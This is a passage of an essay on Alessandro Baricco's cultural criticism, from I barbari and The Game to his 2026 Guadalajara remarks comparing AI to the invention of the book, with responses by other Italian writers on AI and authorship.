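*I barbari* ends at the Great Wall of China. Baricco argues that the wall was not much use as a defence and mainly gave the Chinese a sense of who they were, by marking everyone beyond it as a barbarian. He doesn't think a wall will save anything now either. In his view, people can choose what to carry into the new world, but they will have to let it change on the way.

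Some losses are just losses, however, and Baricco needs a way to tell them from mutations. He later acknowledged the problem in a sequel for the magazine *Wired*. Blitz Quotidiano's *Se l’innovazione è ai margini della rete* quotes him there as saying he had known all along that unmasking depth could bring "the rule of the insignificant" and allow plain stupidity to pass for thought. He added that the outcome depended on people's choices, talent and intelligence. In August 2010 he also debated with Scalfari, in *La Repubblica*, the difference between barbarians and people who are merely barbaric. A blogger's *Discussions continue barbarous* (2010) describes him as having become more measured since the book. The distinction is sensible, but it sorts people by how well they turned out, so it is hard to apply while a change is still going on.

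### *The Game* turns the map upside down

By 2018 nearly everyone had a smartphone and hardly anyone was left outside the wall. Baricco now wanted to know where the invaders had come from. He told Brian Christian, an American technology writer who interviewed him for Lit Hub about the 2020 English translation, that he had pitched *The Game* to his Italian publisher as a "sentimental thriller" and a geographical book made of maps. The Game is his name for the civilisation that the digital revolution produced. He chose it because he believes this civilisation took its basic character from the first video games, and that every digital device is a video game in its underlying logic.

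Baricco argues that a change in how people thought led to digital technology, reversing the common assumption that the technology came first and then changed our minds. Before asking what Google does to the people who use it, he asks what kind of mind would invent it and what that mind was trying to escape. His answer is the twentieth century, when cultivated societies with good schools and great composers produced two world wars, the Holocaust and the atomic bomb. Those societies also had fixed borders, fixed beliefs and powerful elites. Anyone who wanted to make a repetition impossible would try to get everything moving and to remove the experts and officials who stood between people and the world. In Baricco's view, the founders of digital culture built their tools for that purpose, even if few of them would have put it this way.

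Baricco illustrates the change with three machines from an Italian bar. In table football, you grip metal rods, strike a real ball and hear it drop into the goal, with your opponent facing you. Pinball still has a steel ball, but it rolls under glass, and you press two buttons and occasionally shove the machine. *Space Invaders* (1978) has no ball, and you press buttons while everything happens on a screen. With each machine, your hands do less and more of the game happens behind glass. He suggests playing the three in a row to feel the digital revolution physically.

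*Space Invaders* leaves the player in the posture that Baricco takes as the emblem of the new civilisation, a person joined to a keyboard and a screen. He then follows this posture through three periods:

| Period | What happens, in Baricco's account |
|---|---|
| 1981–1998 | Home computers spread, text, sound and images become digital, and the web creates a second world alongside the first. Amazon and Google open for business. |
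| 1999–2007 | People move into that second world with Napster, Wikipedia, Facebook and YouTube. The iPhone puts it in their pockets. |
| 2008–2016 | Apps make passing between the two worlds so easy that people stop noticing the border. The Game is complete. |

Baricco regards the second world, which he calls the *oltremondo* or "world beyond", as real. In his account, both worlds now drive reality, and experience moves between them. A holiday, for example, includes the photographs you post and the replies you read on the beach.

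Readings of the book differ on how deep the change goes. In *Fuga dal Novecento* (2019), Castellucci reads it as describing an anthropological mutation, in which a new human being has fused with keyboard and screen. In *The Game*, a review for a clinical psychology journal, Frisone (2018) describes a passage from *Homo analogicus* to *Homo digitalis*, but notes that some human features remain unchanged. Baricco himself took the milder view, telling Lit Hub that feelings and instincts are the same and "we just move in a different landscape". This view is easier to believe, but it makes "mutation" a rather strong word.

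Christian also worried that the posture is lonely. People play table football together but mostly play *Space Invaders* alone, and he complained that friends can no longer play the popular games on one television. He overstated this, since Nintendo still sells many games that people can play together on one screen. Baricco agreed that you meet more people playing real football than playing *FIFA*, but he thought video games had mainly filled hours when young people used to be alone and bored. He also thought that young people now talk about the games afterwards and watch each other play on YouTube.

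### Did the mentality come first?

Some of the history supports Baricco. Young programmers around MIT wrote *Spacewar!* in 1962 for fun, on a computer that others used for serious research. Ten years later Stewart Brand, who had published the hippie handbook *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote with delight about the game and its players. In the mid-1970s some of the Californians who built computers at home spoke openly of taking the machines away from governments and corporations. They thought computers would help create the freer world they wanted.

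However, the machines were older than this mentality, and the rebels who wanted to escape the twentieth century relied on technology that its institutions had built and funded. The American military paid for much of early computing, bought early microchips for its missiles and funded the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Tim Berners-Lee devised the web at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, to help scientists keep track of documents. *Space Invaders* came from Taito, a Tokyo company that made coin-operated machines and is not known to have shared the rebels' aims.

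*I barbari* also fits badly with the new thesis, because in its wine chapter a technical innovation comes first and the new habits follow. Brand similarly thought that you cannot change people's nature but can change their tools, and so change civilisation. In *The Game*, Baricco cites this maxim as evidence of the rebels' intentions. It is, but it also implies that for everybody else the tool came first. A few hundred people in California may have had the new mentality before they had the machines, but a teenager in Turin probably got it from the Commodore 64.

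Christian raised a further complication, which was that the photo site Flickr and the office messaging service Slack both began as by-products of failed video games. Baricco was delighted and suggested that his whole new civilisation might be "collateral damage" from attempts to make video games. It's a good joke, but it implies that nobody set out to create that civilisation, since collateral damage is by definition unintended.

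It is still fair to make the narrower claim that the counterculture helped decide what computers would be like once they existed. It had a lot to do with why they became small, personal and playful. That is still worth telling people who think technology is beyond human control. Baricco told Christian that the Game's original goal was to overturn twentieth-century culture. Now that it has done so, he thinks people play simply to keep playing. He also thinks it is impossible not to play, and a bad idea to try.

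### Post-experience and fast truth

According to Baricco, people in the old culture started from the confusing surface of an experience and worked down to its essence, where its value lay, usually with the help of a teacher or a critic. Digital designers reversed this by hiding a phone's complexity underneath and putting a simple icon on the surface. People who no longer have to dig can spend their energy moving from one thing to the next, and they find meaning in the connections. Baricco calls this post-experience. It is unstable and takes skill, because skimming many things without connecting them doesn't produce that meaning.

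Baricco has good reason to think that post-experience is real, but he has not shown that a culture could rely on it alone, because somebody still has to do the in-depth work. Engineers spent years on what lies beneath the icon. Baricco's own lecture on Mozart's K. 550 moved lightly because he had a diploma in piano and had listened to music all his life. He also admits to the older habits himself. When Carrión tried to talk to him about a television series, he replied that he doesn't watch them and is a classic twentieth-century reader who happens to be very interested in the twenty-first.

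Baricco argues that truth also changes in the Game, where "the dynamism of truth has become more important than accuracy". An inexact truth that spreads easily now beats an exact one that doesn't. In December 2016, for example, the news that vinyl records had overtaken downloads in Britain spread worldwide. This was true of the money spent in one particular week, and it ignored streaming, but it spread because it matched something people half knew already, that many of them still like owning objects. Baricco is describing how truths now spread, but he also advises people with something accurate to say to learn how to make it spread. The Scuola Holden, as a storytelling school, has a commercial interest in that advice.

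### What went wrong, and the missing word

Baricco has complaints about the Game, although he is often taken for an enthusiast. He argues that it is hard to play and that hardly anyone trains the people who fall behind. It has spread opportunities much more widely than money. A few companies have grown so large that newcomers struggle to compete with them, and a revolt against elites has produced a new elite. It has also encouraged a mass individualism, in which many more people have a strong sense of themselves but don't always know what to do with it. Schools are still run largely as they were in the twentieth century.

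Baricco told Lit Hub that without humanism the Game would create a society that keeps getting better at solving problems but understands less and less why it solves them. His remedy is the contemporary humanities, which he teaches at the Holden. He said this would need a new generation of humanists who are comfortable in the Game, though some of them might be eighty years old.

Other people would call much of what the list describes capitalism, but the word never appears in the book. *The Game Unplugged* (2019), a companion volume by other writers, pointed this out, and Castellucci took up the point. She argues that the word is taboo for Baricco because it belongs to the century that the people of the Game have fled, like immigrants in a land of opportunity who don't want to hear the old vocabulary.

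Her explanation is plausible, and the omission matters. The book does cover money, and Stable Book Group's description of *The Game* advertises the dot-com bubble and the birth of the online venture capitalist. But without a theory of capitalism, Baricco has to treat the giant companies as something that went wrong with the Game, when investors had wanted companies like that from early on. He was better equipped for this in *Next*, where money's need for a larger field drives the whole story. His list of the Game's faults is the nearest thing to a reply, but it admits the problems without discussing what caused them.

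### From the pandemic to *Waterloo*

On 16 March 2020, with northern Italy in lockdown, Baricco talked to Carrión by video for the Centre of Contemporary Culture in Barcelona. He compared the pandemic to a global car accident in which people were still pulling the dead and injured from the wreck and would ask only later how it had happened. Democracy was the ambulance, he said, which explained why everybody suddenly trusted it again. Carrión asked whether the thinkers of the twentieth century could help. Baricco said no, because everything happening, good and bad, was typical of the Game. He said digital tools were spreading awareness faster and saving lives. Carrión compared the virus to one of Baricco's fast truths, light and hard to pin down. The comparison is neat, but inexact truths that spread easily can also kill people in an epidemic.

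In 2022 Baricco released *Novecento. The Source Code*, a recording of himself reading the monologue, as an NFT. An NFT is a digital token whose owner is listed on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can check. Anyone can copy a recording, so the buyer pays for the status of owning the token attached to it. This was an odd choice given Baricco's earlier argument that copies give the *Mona Lisa* its aura, unless he thought the million printed copies of *Novecento* had already given the monologue an aura of its own.

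Baricco returned to the idea of a flight from the twentieth century in October 2025, in an essay about Gaza that he published on Substack and *La Repubblica* reprinted. He read the worldwide revulsion at the war, especially among the young, as a clash between two centuries. He saw the twentieth century as nationalist and warlike, and fiercer because it was dying. Opposing it was a "new continent" of people who did not want to die as their fathers had. He thought the young were slightly ahead of everybody else, and that the digital revolution had made it harder for any elite to dominate.

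Michele Serra, a journalist who had read Baricco with gratitude for decades, disagreed in *La Repubblica* the next day. He replied that the twentieth century had two sides, and that its second half gave Europe its union, feminism, pacifism and a libertarian mood. Baricco himself had shown in *The Game* that the digital revolution would not have happened without that mood. Serra wrote that a handful of owners now hold the web, which looks to him more like the *ancien régime* than a new continent. He also argued that many of those who marched for Gaza would have marched in the days of newsstands and television news.

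Serra's argument is more convincing. If the escape from the twentieth century began in the twentieth century, the two cannot be wholly separate, and Baricco is choosing between two twentieth-century traditions. His hope may still be justified, but the change of century is not evidence for it.

Baricco still dislikes alarmism. When Rojas spoke to him after a breakfast in Guadalajara in 2026 and mentioned Giuliano da Empoli, an Italian-Swiss writer on the new populists, Baricco responded with a gesture between indifference and disapproval. Rojas had the impression that Baricco disliked expressions such as "technofascism" or even "civilisational change". His dislike of the second is surprising, given that he wrote *The Game*, but he presumably objected to the phrase's ominous tone.

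At the same fair he presented *Waterloo*, an essay project on Substack that will combine texts, audio and contributions from other specialists, in Italian and Spanish (Bautista, 2026, *Alessandro Baricco abre su proceso creativo a los lectores*). It opens his creative process to readers, much as the instalments of *I barbari* did in a newspaper twenty years earlier.

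## What has Baricco said about artificial intelligence?

Baricco has said little about artificial intelligence, but his remarks on it also show his dislike of alarmism. He made nearly all of them in a few sentences in Mexico in November 2026, although he had already touched on the subject in *The Game*.

### AlphaGo and the graphics card

When Brian Christian interviewed Baricco for Lit Hub in 2020, he mentioned in passing that *The Game* discusses AI, AlphaGo and deep neural networks. AlphaGo, a program made by the London company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo was an obvious subject for a book that traces a civilisation back to games, and 2016 is the last year in Baricco's chronology.

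A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a position on the board, into an output, such as a promising move. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on millions of positions from human games, then had the program play against itself. One network suggested moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program could look ahead without trying every possibility.

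Christian was more interested in the hardware. Deep neural networks rely on the graphics processor, or GPU, which chipmakers designed for video games, and he pointed out that people discovered only a decade later how well it suited AI. Both jobs need the same kind of arithmetic. To draw a moving scene, a game repeats one simple calculation for a huge number of points. A layer of a neural network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and none depends on another's result, so a GPU can do many at once. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained a record-breaking image-recognition network on two consumer gaming cards.

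This looked to Christian like history repeating itself after Flickr and Slack. He made the remark without asking Baricco what he thought of AI, and Baricco replied about computing power. He said that demand from the video game industry, and partly from pornography, had pushed computing power up, and that something similar had happened in the early days of cinema. This supports a modest version of Baricco's thesis, in which gamers paid for machines that AI researchers later used. It doesn't show that AI is a video game in its underlying logic, as he says every digital device is.

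Christian was also the author of *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, but the subject never came up in the published conversation. Baricco did say that people need to understand the risks of the digital revolution as a whole, because only then can they steer it towards a better world. He also said that digital civilisation has given huge numbers of people emotional experiences that only a few used to have, and that everyone has in effect accepted the "huge risks" of this. His warning about a society that solves problems without knowing why came two years before ChatGPT, in answer to a question about books and the humanities, although it sounds as if he had chatbots in mind. It would be wrong to quote any of these remarks as his view of AI.

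The sources consulted contain no interview from 2021 to 2025 in which Baricco discusses AI.

### The talk in Guadalajara

On 29 November 2026 Baricco opened the literary salon of the Guadalajara book fair, where Italy was the guest of honour. Silvia Lemus, the widow of the Mexican novelist Carlos Fuentes, presented him with the medal named after her husband. He then talked with the Mexican writer Valeria Luiselli and the academic Leonardo Curzio.

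AI was probably a small part of the conversation. In *La escritura es un gesto rapsódico que te lleva*, Bautista (2026) summarizes Baricco's subjects as the solitude of the writer, the ego and the linearity of time. Diario de Yucatán (2026), by contrast, described the whole event as a talk about AI in its headline, *Alessandro Baricco ofrece charla en la Fil sobre la IA*.

Infobae's *Alessandro Baricco sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports Baricco's argument but not the question he was answering. He said that AI does not threaten artistic creation and is a tool that could bring some advantages, as earlier technologies had. He told the audience to be careful and watch what they were losing, but also to be "visionary" and try to understand what they were gaining.

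His example was the invention of the book. Before it, he said, people had to memorise the text of a papyrus, which was often the only copy and was kept in one place. He said the book made this effort unnecessary, and that this was an intellectual loss.

Baricco said that with something as new as AI, it is difficult to know what artistic and intellectual work might lose, and that people should be patient until they understand what humanity will get from it. He was sure they were gaining something. Gains are perhaps harder to understand than losses, he said, but people had to make the effort, above all "we who studied philosophy", who could not make the mistake of seeing only the dangers.

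The boldest claim, that AI is no threat to art, is the reporter's paraphrase, and Baricco's quoted words are more cautious. Infobae puts the words "with AI" in brackets in the line about gains, which normally means that a journalist added them. The headline of El Espectador's *Hay que ser visionarios y tratar de entender qué estamos ganando* (2026) omits the brackets, which makes it look as if Baricco said the whole phrase. The articles are also not independent accounts. El Espectador credits the Spanish news agency EFE, and Infobae's opening sentence closely matches the caption of an EFE photograph in Diario de Yucatán.

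If the paraphrase is accurate, Baricco's argument has a gap, because someone who finds it difficult to know what artists will lose to AI cannot also be sure that it doesn't threaten them. His confidence presumably comes from history, since art has survived every earlier change of this kind, so his argument depends heavily on how well he chose his example.

### Is AI like the invention of the book?

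Baricco's example seems to treat writing, the bound book and printing as one invention, which is forgivable in a live conversation. A papyrus roll is already writing, and in Plato's *Phaedrus* an Egyptian king complains that writing will make people forgetful. The bound book replaced the roll in late antiquity, but a bound manuscript could also be the only copy for hundreds of miles. Copies became plentiful only with printing in the fifteenth century. People also kept memorising long after the invention of writing, and medieval monks who owned psalters still learned all 150 psalms by heart. Memorisation declined more slowly and less completely than he suggested, which if anything helps his case.

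He is also right that nobody could have predicted the gains. A scholar who complained about printed books in 1470 could not have foreseen the modern novel, which depends on cheap copies that people read alone.

However, gains aren't always harder to see than losses. When oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, drivers could hear at once that their engines had stopped knocking, but researchers needed decades to establish that the lead was harming children's brains. Some of AI's benefits are just as obvious, such as having a letter translated in two seconds. Baricco was probably thinking of slower cultural gains, such as a new art form, and his rule is more plausible for those. But he then needs a reason to expect them from AI in particular, because "surely there is something" could be said of almost any invention.

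A bigger difficulty is that a book only keeps what somebody has written, whereas an AI system can write the story. The memorised papyrus is therefore little help in judging whether AI threatens people who write stories. Photography would have been a closer comparison. Painters of portrait miniatures lost most of their trade to it, while painting as a whole went on to Impressionism and Picasso. The claim that AI is no threat to artistic creation leaves out the artists, many of whom can do badly from such a change even when the art does very well.

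AlphaGo, which Baricco had already discussed in his own book, was an even better precedent. In its second game against Lee, it played a move that it had given a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being chosen by a human, and commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Professionals have since studied programs like it and changed how they open a game, a gain that few people expected. But Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player could no longer be the best. Go also differs from fiction because a game has a winner, so players can check that a strange move was good in a way that nobody can check a strange novel.

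The comparison also leaves out AI systems that act on their own. An AI agent can send messages, run programs and spend money while its owner is asleep, but a book has no effect until somebody opens it. An AI system can also do some of a criminal's work, whereas a manual can only explain how to do it. Control of AI is more concentrated too. Printers were at work in more than two hundred European towns by 1500, while only a few companies can afford to train the largest AI systems. Baricco complained about a similar problem in *The Game*, where he wrote of companies too large for newcomers to challenge, but he isn't reported as raising it in Guadalajara.

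Baricco was speaking in a literary salon, and his reported remarks were about artistic and intellectual work, so his analogy about memory and art doesn't fail because it leaves out autonomous agents. It would fail only if somebody used it to show that AI in general is nothing to worry about, and Baricco did not do that. He accepted that there are dangers when he warned against seeing *only* them.

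None of the sources consulted contains a statement by Baricco on alignment, regulation, copyright or the risks of advanced AI. He may have discussed any of these elsewhere, so the lack of a statement in these sources is not evidence of what he thinks.

### Giordano, Valerio and Siti

Other Italian writers had been discussing AI in the newspapers since at least early October. Baricco spoke more than six weeks after the last of the three pieces below, so they were not replies to him.

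The novelist Paolo Giordano, who had just started a new teaching section at the Scuola Holden, took the opposite course. He disconnected his writing computer from the internet and gave up cloud storage, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Ho disconnesso da internet il computer* (2026). He called the network "compromised" and said he could not be at peace with the thought of an entity watching everything he did. He plans to deliver his next novel on a USB stick. These precautions protect his drafts while he is still writing badly and changing his mind, though anybody can scan the novel once it is published. With *Waterloo*, Baricco is inviting readers into that drafting stage.

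Chiara Valerio, a writer who runs the Italian fiction list at the publisher Marsilio, answered Giordano's *Corriere della Sera* article on the day it appeared, 14 October, with an essay in Il Post, *L'AI e Virginia Woolf* (2026). She describes him handing a paper manuscript first to his agent and then to his publisher, and wonders why it had never occurred to her to disconnect. She herself objects to letting a machine certify whether she wrote her own words when it has been fed them, and everybody else's, for years. She leaves typing errors in her social media posts, partly as a joke, as proof that a person wrote them.

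Valerio calls originality a false myth. Her grandmother and the girls who worked with her made doilies with the same stitches and shapes, but an attentive eye could tell that her grandmother's were better proportioned. Valerio concludes that originality lies in how someone makes a thing, which is close to what Baricco wrote about pianists in 1992. She also has a political objection that is missing from his reported remarks. The Italian Republic paid for her education, and she won't ask a machine questions that help train it when its profits never go back to the Republic.

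She did once look at an AI answer by accident. While translating a letter that Virginia Woolf wrote in 1932, she suspected that one phrase was a line of verse and typed it into Google. Google's Gemini attributed it to a poem that Robert Lowell published in 1946.

The novelist Walter Siti was more curious about what the machines can do. In a conversation with the critic Gianluigi Simonetti, published in il Giornale on 6 October as *I grandi scrittori scoprono cose ancora ignote* (2026), he says an AI system can invent a dream, even a very dreamlike one, although the headline quotes him as saying that AI can simulate but cannot dream. He doubts that any hidden thread would connect four dreams invented by an AI. A novelist sometimes notices only at the end that two distant parts of a book are connected, and learns something from it. Siti attributes this to the unconscious, where repressed things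 come back as symptoms. He says a machine represses nothing because it forgets everything when you switch it off.

That last part is out of date, since common chatbots can now keep notes from one conversation to the next. And if you ask for all four dreams in one conversation, the system's input includes the first three when it writes the fourth. Siti could rightly reply that remembering isn't the same as repressing, but then readers could test whether the thread is missing by looking for connections in four dreams by a machine and four by a novelist, without knowing which were which.

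Siti is more worried about readers. He fears that books made with AI will leave them unable to tell a style that took a lifetime to build from a standard one. Simonetti thinks this has already happened in much commercial fiction, and even in more respectable entertainment, where he defies anyone to identify the machine's work. Siti and Beppe Cottafavi once used AI to produce a story in the manner of the late novelist Michela Murgia. It was indistinguishable from some of the stories her publisher released after her death. Siti said those stories seemed rather standard, and that this was perhaps why she had left them unpublished.
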